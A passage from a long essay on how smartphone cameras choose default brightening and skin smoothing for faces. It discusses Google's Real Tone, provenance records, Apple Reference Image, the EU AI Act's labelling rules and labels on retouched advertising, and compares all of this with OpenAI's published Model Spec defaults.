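| 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% | 50% |

The formula assumes that people who dislike smoothing are no more likely than others to discover the setting. They probably are more likely, which would lower the last two figures. Even so, a company that knows only f can't tell whether people keep the default because they like it or because they haven't found the setting.

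People who have seen both versions would provide better evidence. A company could show owners their own portrait with and without smoothing, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which one they want to keep. It would also need to ask people who are photographed but don't own the phone, and to report the answers separately for people with freckles, scars or dark skin, because an overall majority could hide their preferences. Making owners pick a setting before first use would collect some of this evidence automatically.

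The company could also randomize the default among people who have seen the comparison. If about 70% end up with smoothing on whether it started on or off, their inaction does reflect a preference. If it's 90% when smoothing starts on and 30% when it starts off, most of them are keeping whatever setting the phone came with.

Published research only partly answers this question. Zeng's observers compared versions of test pictures rather than pictures of themselves. DXOMARK's 2023 study is more relevant because the judges included the people in the portraits. The judges were more satisfied with a professional photographer's versions than with the phones'. The study didn't isolate smoothing or any other setting, but it gives little reason to think that people who keep a phone's default would still choose it after seeing an alternative.

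## If no rendering is neutral, what can justify a default?

People often keep a default they never approved of, so a company needs a reason for choosing it other than that people keep it. The principle that a camera should accurately show what was in front of it may not settle the choice, because a picture can match the light the sensor measured, what a person in the room saw, what that person remembers, or what somebody would like to see, and these can differ greatly.

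### One backlit portrait

In *Project Indigo*, Levoy and Kainz (2025) give an example from an experimental camera app they helped build at Adobe. The photo shows two people sitting indoors in front of a window, with a sunlit cliff outside. In the version that preserves the scene's relative brightnesses, the cliff is nearly white and the faces are nearly black.

Some rough numbers show why. Suppose that the light outside is 100 times as strong as the light in the room and that the cliff reflects 40% of it. One of the sitters has the dark skin from the wall example, with a reflectance of 0.08. The cliff then sends the camera

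(0.40 × 100) / 0.08 = 500

times as much light as the face. With the cliff at full white, the face lands at 0.002, which is about level 7 of 255 on a screen.

Nobody in the room saw the face as black, because eyes adapt as they move from the window to the sitter and the brain partly discounts differences in lighting. If the brain discounted them completely, the face would appear at level 80, as it does beside a white wall in the same light. To reproduce this, the software has to brighten the face by a factor of 40 while leaving the cliff unchanged.

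There is no such formula for memory or preference, so the last two rows of the table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that a friend, who usually sees the sitter in better light, remembers a slightly brighter face, and that the sitter prefers an even brighter one.

| What the picture matches | Level of the face | Brightening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured light | 7 | none |
| What people in the room saw | up to 80 | up to 40 times |
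| The friend's memory | 90 | 51 times |
| The sitter's preference | 100 | 64 times |

The biggest jump by far is from the first row to the second. A lot of processing that looks like tampering to an engineer with a light meter makes the picture look more accurate to someone who was there.

The last row would probably change with the person in the photo. Pamela Chen, who leads Apple's research on camera aesthetics, said in PetaPixel's *How Apple’s Next-Gen Photographic Styles Transform iPhone Photography* that two people with exactly the same skin tone can prefer different renderings of themselves. Apple found that the preference depends on where and when people grew up, and on how they feel that day. A camera that measured skin perfectly could therefore still fail to produce the picture its owner wants.

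Matching what the eye sees has a drawback too. Levoy and Kainz brightened the people and darkened the view until both were visible. This made the faces more accurate, but it also made the highlights on a man's jeans as bright as the sunlit grass outside, so the order of brightness in the picture was wrong.

### What phone makers call a photograph

Executives at the three best-known phone makers took public positions on this question in 2024, mostly because of arguments about AI editing. Samsung's Patrick Chomet, discussing whether its moon pictures were fake, said that "there is no such thing as a real picture". He saw no line between a real picture and an optimized one, because any sensor only reproduces what it captures (The Verge, 2024).

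Jon McCormack, who runs camera software at Apple, disagreed that September. He called a photograph "a personal celebration of something that really, actually happened", which MacStories' *Apple's Definition of a "Photo"* called a great baseline. Android Authority's *Apple and Google disagree on what a photo is* (2024) describes Google as helping users capture romanticized memories and Apple as sticking to what was concrete.

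PetaPixel's *If You Care About Photography, Apple's Approach Should Have You Cheering* (2024) sided with Apple, mainly out of alarm at how freely other companies were handing out generative tools. The worry is reasonable, but McCormack's definition gives almost no guidance on defaults. All four rows of the table satisfy it, because the sitter really sat by the window in each. A phone could also remove every freckle from the sitter's face, and the photo would still be a celebration of something that happened. *What Is a Photo?*, a post on a software developer's blog, makes much the same complaint, asking what the definition has to do with what Apple's camera app does.

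Google at least chooses a standard, memory, but it doesn't specify whose memory counts when the photographer and the sitter remember the face differently. Apple has since made a narrower promise with Apple Reference Image. It concerns what the sensor captured, and applies only to people who turn the feature on.

### The case for doing less

Some photographers would rather the phone left the picture alone. In August 2024, Halide, an iPhone camera app, added a mode that skips Apple's processing. Sandofsky (2024) explains in *Process Zero* that the mode develops a single exposure without AI. In *The Process Zero Manual*, Lux contrasts this with the standard iPhone camera, which combines several pictures, brightens people and makes the sky a bit bluer.

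Sandofsky's best argument is that "many technical decisions are inherently subjective". He likes some noise in his pictures, and Apple's software removes it along with detail. He accepts that most iPhone users may prefer the cleaner version, but objects that he had no way to decline it.

He also acknowledges that Process Zero gets noisy in the dark, and that someone photographing a room with a bright window has to choose which part to expose properly. In the backlit portrait, an exposure that puts the face at level 80 would make the cliff 40 times too bright to show. Sebastiaan de With, Halide's other founder, wrote on Product Hunt that the results "can be far worse" and that the point is control and preference.

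Levoy and Kainz reject the idea of a "zero-process" photo because sensor readings always need some processing to become a picture. They think photographers actually want a more natural look, and their app produces that look using an AI model that makes mild adjustments.

The two teams also disagree about merging frames. Sandofsky blames it for lost detail, because the software has to guess how the frames line up. Levoy and Kainz merge up to 32 frames and say this preserves texture because the picture needs less smoothing. Both can be right, since aligning frames is harder when something moves. If a sitter holds still, the app that does more computing may well show their pores more faithfully.

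*Halide Mark III*, on the App Store, now offers Process Zero alongside a set of "Looks" designed with a Hollywood colourist. Because minimal processing is now one style among several, it is easier to defend as a user's choice than as the true rendering.

### What follows from having no neutral setting

If no setting is neutral, whoever chooses the default has to give a reason for it, even when they label it "natural" or "unprocessed." Turning a feature off is also a choice. A company that declines to brighten backlit faces has chosen to show dark-skinned people in front of windows as silhouettes.

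Even if no setting is neutral, some are worse than others. Every flat map distorts something, but a map that puts Paris in Spain is still wrong. The ashen skin that the machinery dealer complained about to Roth matched neither the light nor what anyone saw, remembered or preferred. Chomet was right that all pictures involve processing, but that doesn't justify any particular processing Samsung does.

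The disagreements are also smaller than the slogans suggest. People might argue for a long time about whether the face in the backlit portrait should be at 80 or 100, but hardly anyone would argue for 7.

### Six grounds and two cases

A company could defend a default on at least six grounds. It could appeal to fidelity, meaning here what people present would have seen, or to what most people prefer. It could show that the camera works equally well for different groups, or that the people affected agree to the change once told about it. It could point out that the change is easy to undo. Or it could adopt a cautious rule of leaving a person's recognizable features alone when in doubt.

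The table applies these to brightening a dark face that the camera has underexposed, and to smoothing skin.

| Ground | Brightening the face | Smoothing the skin |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Passes, up to a point | Fails for freckles, may pass for pores |
| Majority preference | Probably passes | Probably passes if mild |
| Equal quality | Passes | Fails |
| Endorsement once told | Likely, but untested | Divided |
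| Ease of reversal | Mostly passes | Fails unless the phone keeps a copy |
| Caution about likeness | Passes if it stops in time | Fails |

Fidelity is the most useful justification because it sets a limit on how far the software should adjust a picture. In the wall example, the averaging rule left the dark-skinned face at level 44. Brightening it about 3.2 times brings it to 80, where it has the right relation to the wall and to a lighter face beside it. Brightening it further, to 118, would make it match the lighter face under face metering, but the picture would be less faithful. Freckle removal has no equivalent target, because each freckle removed takes the picture further from what people saw.

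There is a decent argument for some smoothing, though. A person with normal vision can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, or 0.6 millimetres at two metres. Many pores are smaller than that, so someone across the table doesn't see them, while a sharp photograph viewed close up may show every one. Softening them arguably restores what the eye saw. But a freckle two millimetres across is visible at two metres, so the argument doesn't cover freckles, moles or most scars.

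Majority preference is hardly a basis for distinguishing between brightening a dark portrait and applying a beauty filter. DXOMARK's judges often rejected dark portraits, and the beauty filter that Gulati and colleagues tested raised the attractiveness ratings of 96% of faces. Levoy and Kainz write that most camera apps make faces lighter and skin smoother, and that consumer preference partly drives this "smartphone look". A company that relied on majority preference alone could justify both changes, and could also justify lightening everyone's skin if enough buyers liked it.

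If the aim is equally good portraits for everyone, a default should brighten, because underexposure mostly harms the people whom phones already photograph worst. It should not smooth skin, because smoothing does little harm to portraits of people with clear skin and a lot to portraits of people with freckles or scars. But this aim isn't a sufficient justification on its own either, since a company could meet it by making light-skinned people's portraits worse, which nobody would want.

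There is little direct evidence of endorsement. Parents in 1950s Rochester complained when their children's faces were lost in shadow, and few sitters seem likely to ask for level 7. Chen's findings suggest that sitters would disagree about the exact level. The disagreement over smoothing is more basic, since Samsung reported that customers loved a filter that Mel Wells wanted removed.

Whether an edit can be undone depends on what the file stores as well as on what controls the software offers. An owner can darken a brightened face again with little loss, unless the brightening also burnt out the background. But smoothing can reduce a faint freckle's contrast to less than one brightness level, and an ordinary picture file stores only whole levels, so no slider can bring the freckle back. A phone could solve this by keeping the data it now discards. McCormack told PetaPixel that Apple's newer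 Photographic Styles, which change tone and colour, keep enough data to return to the starting point later. Even then, the person photographed often can't undo the edit because they don't have the file.

Comparing the brightening of an underexposed face with the removal of freckles is arguably unfair to smoothing, because the first is a repair and the second is a cosmetic change. Smoothing would be easier to justify if it removed coloured speckle from a forehead and the brightening made a dark face match a pale one. "Brightening" and "smoothing" are therefore too broad to approve or reject as categories, and a justification has to cover a particular change made by a particular amount. Still, there are several independent reasons to brighten an underexposed face, while a default that removes freckles has little to support it except popularity.

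### Google's Real Tone

The fullest public attempt to justify a default for rendering skin is Real Tone, a set of changes to face processing that Google launched with the Pixel 6 in 2021. In *Image equity*, Koenigsberger (2021), Google's lead for the project, acknowledged that the company had struggled with bias against people of colour. He named over-brightening and unnaturally desaturated skin among the faults that poorly tested imaging tools can produce.

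Google worked with outside photographers, cinematographers and other image makers known for their pictures of people of colour, including Kira Kelly, Deun Ivory and Adrienne Raquel. They told its engineers where the camera went wrong and helped add portraits of people of colour to the training data. On its store pages, Google says its experts have taken thousands of portraits in difficult lighting and made its datasets "25 times more diverse", without explaining how it measures diversity.

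Google used the new portraits to retrain the face detector, so that the later steps could find more faces. It then adjusted its white balance models to render the nuances of darker skin, and its exposure models to show people "as you are — not unnaturally darker or brighter". With that phrase, Google appeals to fidelity and rules out errors in both directions.

Two other changes are easier to check against physics. Stray light inside the lens adds roughly the same brightness to everything near it. If it adds 0.02, a face at 0.08 becomes 25% brighter, while a face at 0.35 becomes about 6% brighter. Dark skin therefore looks washed out first, and Google added an algorithm to reduce the effect. Dark skin also reflects less light, so a camera that compensates with a longer exposure risks more blur. Google's software now takes motion into account when it sets the exposure.

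These changes do well on fidelity and equal quality, but the evidence that they worked is weaker. Koenigsberger reported that the collaborators rated the Pixel 6 best for people of colour in a survey comparing top phones, but he did not give the number of raters or their scores. The raters had also helped to design the product. They may well be excellent judges, but they are not a sample of the people Google's customers photograph. He also praised the collaborators for depictions that are both "beautiful and accurate", but the backlit portrait shows that these aims can lead to different settings.

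There are few outside checks. ABC7 News' *Image equity* compared the Pixel 6 with a Samsung Galaxy S21 and an iPhone 13 Pro. In one comparison, the two people photographed preferred the Pixel, and the article records no complaints from them about it. The Samsung pictures came out softer and bluer, and the iPhone picture darker. The reporters also posed people with a range of skin tones in front of a window. The test was sensible but tiny. DXOMARK's judges in Riyadh provide better evidence. They preferred a newer Pixel partly for its natural skin tones, though they were judging whole cameras. Because Google applies Real Tone underneath every style, nobody outside the company can photograph the same face with and without it.

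Google also had a financial interest. An award entry for the advertising campaign, published by Love the Work, credits the campaign with a 7% rise in people's intention to buy the phone. That interest is a reason to want independent tests, but it is also mildly encouraging, because a company that can sell equal quality has a reason to keep working on it.

### How AI laboratories publish their defaults

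A chatbot needs defaults too, since most people never specify how blunt or balanced its answers should be. OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines a default as the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference, and sorts the rules by what it takes to change them. Users cannot override hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb. They can override stronger defaults, such as objectivity, but only by asking explicitly. Weaker defaults, such as tone, can shift with the context of the conversation.

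OpenAI's reason for the middle category applies well to faces. It does not want a model to become less truthful because it has guessed what someone would like. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in the current version, from 29 October 2026, the model may argue for one side if a user asks, but should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear. A camera designed to smooth skin because its owner would probably be flattered relies on the kind of inference that OpenAI tells its models to avoid.

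*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version stating that the model should consider how a user might respond to more information, but should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Likewise, a phone maker may be right that most customers would endorse a default if they knew about it, but it still hasn't asked them.

OpenAI's practical reason for publishing all this is that readers can then tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. iPhone XS owners had to wait for Apple to explain whether it had meant to smooth their faces, and TikTok's users never found out. OpenAI also keeps a dated record of changes. *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that in January the company unintentionally lowered one setting for how long a model thinks, and restored it on 4 February.

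The Model Spec is far from a full justification. OpenAI writes it, interprets it and admits that its models don't yet fully follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking people where they disagree with the document. However, OpenAI doesn't have to act on their answers.

Mowshowitz makes two criticisms that a camera company should take seriously. He thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with hard cases. He also objects that OpenAI described the change as retiring style guidance when it removed passages about curiosity and loving humanity, which he doesn't regard as matters of style. Whether or not he is right, the label "style" can hide a value judgment in a document, just as the label "noise reduction" can in a camera.

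### What a camera's page would contain

A phone maker could publish a similar page for its camera, with an entry for each default that affects people's faces. An entry for brightening might read:

> When a face comes out darker than it looked in the room, the camera brightens it, but only until a white object in the same light would reach full white. The rule is the same for every skin tone.

An entry for skin might read:

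> The camera removes sensor noise from skin as strongly as from any other surface with the same brightness and texture. It keeps freckles, moles and scars. If they disappear, please report a bug.

Both are useful because either could turn out to be false for a particular phone. Google's promise not to make anyone "unnaturally" brighter is much harder to test, because Google doesn't say how much brightening counts as unnatural.

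Each entry would also need to include the reason for the default and the evidence behind it. If the company relies on preference, readers need to know how many people it asked, whether they were judging their own faces, and how many disagreed. If it relies on equal quality, it should report errors in brightness and colour separately for each skin tone, perhaps using the Monk scale. The company should also describe hard cases, such as a birthmark that the software might mistake for a shadow or a mixed group in front of a window. Finally, it should explain how owners can change the setting, or state that they can't, and list past changes with their dates.

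Google has already published part of this for Real Tone. It names its collaborators, and its product page lists six areas it changed. Those pages give no target for skin brightness, no results by skin tone and no record of disagreement among the experts.

A learned model has no rule to write down, but a company can still test the model against a written document, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a public set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow it. A camera company could do the same with a fixed set of scenes. For example, it could photograph people whose freckles it has counted, then count them again in the pictures.

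Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse for not disclosing a default. OpenAI publishes a description of the behaviour it wants, which competitors can read, but leaves out the details of training. A phone maker could likewise state how bright it makes a face without publishing the code. Rivals could probably measure this anyway with a light meter and a few volunteers.

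## How can people be told what was changed?

Few people would read a page about their camera's defaults, even a good one. They are more likely to notice a sign in the camera app, which Google tried in 2020.

### Google's rules for face retouching

That October Google published design guidelines for face retouching, its term for beauty filters, and started applying them to its Pixel phones. Google's *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020) recommends that retouching be off by default. If someone turns it on, a small sign should show this in both the live preview and the finished picture. Apps should avoid words like "beautification" and "slimming", which imply that something is wrong with the person. They should also show people what the feature does, for example by putting pictures retouched to different degrees on one screen.

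The Pixel 4a and Pixel 5 had retouching off by default. Google called the feature "Face retouching" and replaced the sparkles in its icon with an editing pen. In *More controls and transparency for your selfies*, Google also promised an update that would explain what each setting changes.

Google worried that people who discover a filter was already on may take it as a criticism of their face, and that people who never discover it may compare themselves with the filtered version and be shocked by an unfiltered one. Leaving the filter off by default deals with both worries. A sign on the screen helps only with the second, and it could make the first worse by showing people that their phone came set up to alter their face.

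The evidence behind the guidelines is thin. Google says its studies found that photos can harm people's wellbeing when they don't know a filter is on. Data on this would fill a gap in the published research, but Google gives only two results from its studies in four countries. It reports that 80% of parents worried about filters and that two-thirds of teenagers said their peers had bullied them over how they looked in selfies. Neither figure measures the effect of an unnoticed filter, and Google doesn't report its sample sizes or questions.

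Google also cites a survey by an association of facial plastic surgeons, in which 72% of members reported seeing patients in 2019 who wanted surgery to improve their selfies. The figure is a share of surgeons, so one who saw a single such patient all year counts as much as one who saw fifty.

Still, turning a beauty filter off by default doesn't require strong evidence of harm. Owners who want the filter can turn it on, and the others get photos without it.

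I'm less convinced by the value-neutral wording. A control that can only smooth and lighten skin reflects a beauty standard whatever it is called, and "Face retouching: low" makes that standard less obvious than Huawei's "Whiten" did. The neutral name is an improvement only if it comes with the description of each change.

The guidelines also cover only what a company chooses to call retouching. A Pixel can correctly show that retouching is off while its exposure, white balance and noise reduction still affect how a face looks. The guidelines don't call for an indicator for those steps, which affect far more pictures than retouching does.

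Other Android phone makers don't seem to have publicly adopted the rules. Google said it had shared them with partners, but it named only Snapchat as agreeing, and Snapchat makes an app rather than phones. Honor's support page still uses the beauty and whitening terms that Google wanted to avoid.

### Records attached to the file

A notice in the camera app reaches only the person using the phone, so the information has to travel with the picture to reach anyone else. The best-known way to do this is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with Google on its steering committee. The standard is for provenance records, which companies call Content Credentials. These are signed data attached to a picture that describe how it was captured and changed.

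C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how software builds a record. The software first writes statements about the picture, such as when it was made and with what program. One statement ties the record to the picture, typically with a hash, a short code that is calculated from the file's data and changes if the data changes. The software then lists the statements in a "claim" and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

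If someone lightens a face in the picture and saves it without updating the record, the hash no longer matches, so the viewing app can show an error. Software that supports the standard instead adds a new record that refers to the old one and describes the edit.

The signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since. A phone maker decides how much to include, so signed statements can still be incomplete.

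The records classify pictures using *Digital Source Type*, a vocabulary from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. It has separate categories for plain digital captures, images created by generative AI and pictures edited with generative AI. In September 2024 IPTC added "computational capture", which covers pictures that a device automatically merges from several frames without generative AI. The definition specifically includes the HDR processing in phone cameras. IPTC explains that phones merge frames to create "a visually improved image", but doesn't specify who judged it to be improved.

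Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, labels every photo it takes with this category. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain why Google didn't limit its records to AI-edited pictures. If only AI-edited pictures carry a label, people wrongly assume that unlabeled ones are free of AI, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Google would rather separate pictures that have proof of how they were made from pictures that don't.

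That is a good argument, but it also applies to Google's own wording. According to Google's help page, an ordinary Pixel 10 photo appears in Google Photos with the line "Media captured with a camera". Cropping the photo adds a line about non-AI editing tools, but the description would not change if the camera had lightened someone's skin or removed their freckles before saving the file. Someone who sees "Edited with AI tools" on some pictures may well assume that the faces in the others were not altered.

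The standard could hold much more. In *C2PA Investigations* (Bray, 2025), a software developer shows the record of a photo he edited in Adobe's Lightroom. It lists individual adjustments, such as exposure, with a value of 60. C2PA also describes how to mark the region of a picture that AI has altered. A phone could use these features to record that it smoothed the skin in a particular face at level 2.

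IPTC's existing categories don't fit that case very well. One covers sharpening and noise reduction by an algorithm, but only if a human "initiated or configured" them. Engineers did configure a phone's default smoothing, so a company could use the category, but most readers would probably take it to mean the photographer had done the smoothing.

*Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, says that the standard should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". This is sensible because a standards body is poorly placed to decide whether a portrait should keep its freckles. But someone still has to decide which changes should be mentioned, and at present these include crops but not default skin settings.

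The records are also easy to miss. In Google Photos, a viewer has to open the picture's menu, choose "About" and scroll down to "How this was made". The web version doesn't show them. If a picture has no record, Google adds one when the owner saves an AI edit, but not when the owner saves an edit made with ordinary tools. A strong smoothing filter that doesn't use AI could therefore go unrecorded, while a small repair with generative AI would be recorded.

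### Apple Reference Image

Apple's approach lets people compare two pictures. As Apple (2026) describes it, the iPhone 18 Pro's Reference mode works in four steps:

1. The owner turns the feature on and takes a photo in Reference mode. 9to5Mac, describing a test version of the software, places the switch in the camera's settings and says it is off by default.
2. The sensor signs the data it records, so that later changes to the data are detectable.
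3. The phone sends the signed data to Private Cloud Compute, a system of Apple servers designed to keep users' data private even from Apple. The servers develop it into a reference image that nobody can alter.
4. A viewer opens the reference next to the main photo in the Photos app and looks for differences.

Apple compares the reference to a digital negative. Viewers could use the feature to find an edit that no label mentions, because they don't depend on a company to list what it changed. For example, if a mole appears in the reference but not in the main photo, viewers can tell that something removed it.

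But the reference still needs tone mapping, so it includes some of the judgments that a viewer might want to check. If both versions brighten a dark face by the same amount, the comparison won't reveal it. If the versions differ in noise, contrast and colour, the viewer can see that the face has changed but not which step changed it. A better way for a phone to reveal its skin smoothing would be to show two versions that differ only in the smoothing.

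The feature also covers few of the photographs in which people worry about their faces. Only the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max can take reference images, using the new sensor in the rear Main camera. Selfies presumably get none. Google reported in 2020 that Android users took more than 70% of their photos with the front camera, so this would be a large gap if iPhone owners behave similarly.

At launch the feature wasn't available in China. Owners in the EU could view reference images but not capture them with an iPhone 18 Pro. Even where the feature is available, owners have to opt in, and many people keep the default. Most people who appear in someone else's picture will have no reference image to compare it with.

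The way people take photos may be a second obstacle. Someone who expects a dispute, such as a photojournalist, has a reason to turn on Reference mode beforehand, but someone photographing a birthday party is unlikely to turn it on in case a guest later wonders why her freckles are missing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on the systems' output, including existing pictures that the AI has manipulated. People must have some means of detecting the mark. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

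The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. It began on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). It is therefore too early to say how phone makers will comply.

The Act doesn't require a mark if a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or if it does not substantially alter the input data or its meaning. The Act doesn't define either exception further, and most of what a phone does to a photo could plausibly fall under one of them.

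In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) show how hard it is to apply these exceptions to photographs. They point out that a camera already processes every picture, often without the user knowing. Using AI can't be enough to make an edit non-standard, because then the exception for AI systems would be pointless.

One of Meding and Sorge's examples is Best Take, a Google feature that replaces a face in a group photo with the same person's face from another shot taken within seconds. Best Take is designed to change a facial expression, unlike panoramas and HDR pictures, which also combine several shots but are generally accepted. A mood can change in ten seconds. Someone might stop smiling because the others are laughing at them, and the software could put the smile back. Meding and Sorge conclude that such a picture could be a deep fake, which the Act defines as AI-made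 or AI-manipulated content that would falsely appear authentic.

They are more relaxed about Samsung phones that add detail to pictures of the moon, since the moon does look like that. They see a problem mainly when the software mistakes something else for the moon, or when viewers assume that the rest of the picture is equally detailed. Faces are a harder case because they don't all have the same known appearance, so a model that fills in a typical cheek will get many people's cheeks wrong.

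### How large is a substantial change?

Meding and Sorge's best argument concerns the exception for input data that has not been substantially altered. They edited a photograph in two ways, adding a pistol in one version and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. The average pixel difference from the original was the same for both versions, 1.83.

Their measure is the root mean squared difference. If N is the number of pixel values and dᵢ is the change in each, it is

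RMS = √((1/N) Σ dᵢ²)

Freckles give a similar result. Suppose a grey portrait has a million pixels, and software removes 200 freckles of 20 pixels each by making every freckle pixel 15 levels brighter. The difference is

√(4,000 × 15² / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.95

Brightening a whole portrait by one level out of 255 is a change nobody would see, yet it gives a difference of 1. Removing every freckle from the face gives a smaller difference.

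The Act exempts a system that doesn't substantially alter the data *or* its meaning. Meding and Sorge feared that a company could therefore use a small pixel difference to excuse a large change in meaning, and they recommended deleting the exception for input data.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) mostly closes this loophole without changing the law. Its guidelines treat an alteration as substantial if either the data or its meaning has changed significantly, so the added pistol would count, however few pixels it covered. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

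The guidelines have probably been formally adopted. In July the Commission approved only their content. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says they apply from formal adoption, once all the language versions are ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers 23 language versions and describes the guidelines as adopted, but gives no adoption date.

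### Skin and faces in the guidelines

Section 4.3 of the guidelines lists examples of edits that need a mark and edits that don't. The table applies these examples to changes that phones and apps have made to faces. The last column is an interpretation, and it assumes that the software counts as an AI system.

| Change | Closest example in the guidelines | Does it need a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing noise across the picture | Noise reduction for clarity | No |
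| Brightening a face lost in shadow | Minor lightening | Probably not |
| Making a person's skin paler | Altering a person's skin colour | Yes |
| Reshaping a jaw | Substantial facial modification | Yes, if the change is large enough |
| Removing freckles | Either a non-substantive cosmetic edit or a substantial facial modification | Unclear |

It is good that the European Commission's guidelines list skin colour, because an AI beauty filter that lightens skin can't easily pass as standard editing. But the guidelines also exempt minor lightening, and lightening a picture of a face also lightens the skin.

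In the wall example, brightening the dark-skinned face from level 44 to 80 made the picture more faithful, but going on to 118 made the face too light. Both steps are about 16 units on the CIELAB lightness scale, the first from about 18 to 34 and the second from 34 to 49.5. A regulator couldn't tell the correction from the distortion by size alone, and would need to know what the face looked like in the room.

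Under the guidelines, the test is whether a change affects the "meaning, style or intent" of the content. This works well when the change involves a pistol. When it involves a freckle, the answer depends on the viewer. A stranger would find the same meaning in the portrait with or without the freckle, but the person in it might not recognize herself without it.

The law also covers only AI systems, so it probably doesn't apply to a beauty filter that uses a fixed formula, such as the bilateral filter. It would apply to a neural network trained to produce exactly the same picture, even though the difference in technique doesn't matter to people whose freckles have been removed.

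Even when a picture needs a mark, the people in it may never find out, because the mark is for software to read. The Act says people must get the information by the time they are first exposed to the content, but the European Commission interprets this as the moment somebody decides to check. Providers also don't have to record a picture's history, so a mark could show that AI had manipulated a portrait without revealing that it had made the person paler.

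Article 50(4) requires a visible label only for deep fakes, and only from those who use AI professionally. The guidelines say that "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" may be too minor to create a deep fake, depending on the context. But they list an AI-generated product picture as a deep fake if it misleads people by making the product look more appealing than it is. In a face cream advert, the advertiser's duty to label may therefore be clearer for a misleading picture of the cream than for a model's retouched face.

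### Labels on retouched advertising

Since October 2017, France has required the words "Photographie retouchée" on commercial photographs of models if software has made their bodies look thinner or heavier. The rule covers only body shape, so it doesn't apply to skin smoothing. A 2023 French law on influencers also covers changes to the face.

Norway's rule is more relevant to phone defaults. Since July 2022, advertisers and influencers there have had to label advertising in which they have altered a person's body shape, size or skin. An influencer whose phone smooths skin by default could presumably break this rule without knowing it. Neither country's advertising rules require the phone maker to warn her.

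In most experiments on such labels, women who saw fashion pictures labelled as retouched felt no better about their own bodies than women who saw the same pictures without a label. In some, a label that named the altered body part drew more attention to that part. Similarly, the girls in the Dutch experiment on edited Instagram selfies noticed the filters and still reported a lower body image. Knowing that a picture is edited doesn't seem to stop people from comparing themselves with it.

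These experiments tested whether labels protect viewers' feelings, but labels can also inform decisions. A doctor who learns that a phone smoothed a patient's skin can ask for another picture, and a juror who learns that a photograph was altered can give it less weight. Whether labels would work well in these cases is an open question.

### If every photograph has a label

A common objection is that almost every phone photograph is enhanced, so an honest label would appear on all of them and inform nobody. This is true of a label that reads only "enhanced", because viewers who already expect it learn nothing from it and will soon stop looking for it.

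The objection is less convincing against a label that gives an amount. "Skin smoothing: level 2" still distinguishes a picture from one at level 0 or level 8, even if every picture has a level. A company could also show a visible notice only when a change passes a threshold, such as a noticeable shift in skin colour, and record other changes only in the file. Choosing the threshold would be another value judgment, but the company could publish it.

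The objection is also wrong to assume that a person has to read every label, because software can read them. A clinic's upload page could check the provenance record and prompt the patient for a new photo if the phone had smoothed the skin. The patient would see a message only in that case. This would work only if the phone recorded the smoothing and the record survived the upload. Apps that strip records from pictures would prevent this.

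### Labels or both versions?

Seeing both versions is probably more useful to an ordinary owner than reading a label. "Level 2" means little to someone who has never seen level 0. With two portraits side by side, the owner can see whether the freckles are gone without knowing any technical terms. Google reached the same view in 2020, noting that subtle retouching is easier to spot in still pictures than in a live preview, and easier still when both versions are on one screen. People also discovered Samsung's smoothing, TikTok's altered jaws and YouTube's processing of Shorts through comparisons.

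To show a before-and-after comparison, the phone has to keep a second version of the photo, or enough data to rebuild it. Its designers also have to choose what the second version looks like, and a badly lit, noisy "before" picture would make almost any default look good. A fair comparison would change one thing at a time, for example by turning off skin smoothing while keeping the same exposure and noise reduction.

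Attaching an unedited copy to a shared photo also raises a privacy problem, because someone who deliberately hid a scar may not want every recipient to see it. The phone could keep the unedited copy for its owner and attach only a written record of the changes to the shared file. But then the other people in the photo couldn't compare the two versions, even though the phone changed their faces.

The two methods therefore suit different people. The owner can compare both versions on the phone, ideally before sharing a picture. A doctor or a court usually receives only the file, so they need a record of what was changed and how strongly. Neither method does much for a stranger in the background who never sees the picture. Only a default that doesn't alter faces really protects that person.

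## Should each person get a different default?

Any single default will disappoint some people, so phone makers have started letting it vary in four main ways. The owner can pick a lasting style, the phone can ask for a choice when the camera first opens, software can learn a person's taste from ratings or edits, or the company can tune its cameras by region or by the skin tone they detect.

### Styles that owners pick

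Apple introduced Photographic Styles with the iPhone 13 in 2021. The owner chooses a default style and the camera applies it to every later picture, according to MacRumors' instructions for the iPhone 16. That phone had six "undertone" styles for skin, called Standard, Neutral, Cool Rose, Rose Gold, Gold and Amber. The software recognizes skin, hair and clothing and adjusts what a "brighter" style does to each, so the styles don't tint the whole frame evenly. Jon McCormack told PetaPixel that Apple moved its tone and colour adjustments later in the pipeline, which makes them easier to redo.

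In 2025 Apple added a style called Bright, which it said would "brighten skin tones" and make colours more vibrant (Apple, 2025). The photographer Austin Mann was impressed with it, and describes a portrait in which Bright lifted the shadows under a man's cap and kept his skin tone natural (Mann, 2025). Using the style to repair an underexposed face is easy to defend. But Apple describes it as brightening skin in general, and there doesn't seem to be a matching style that deepens skin tones.

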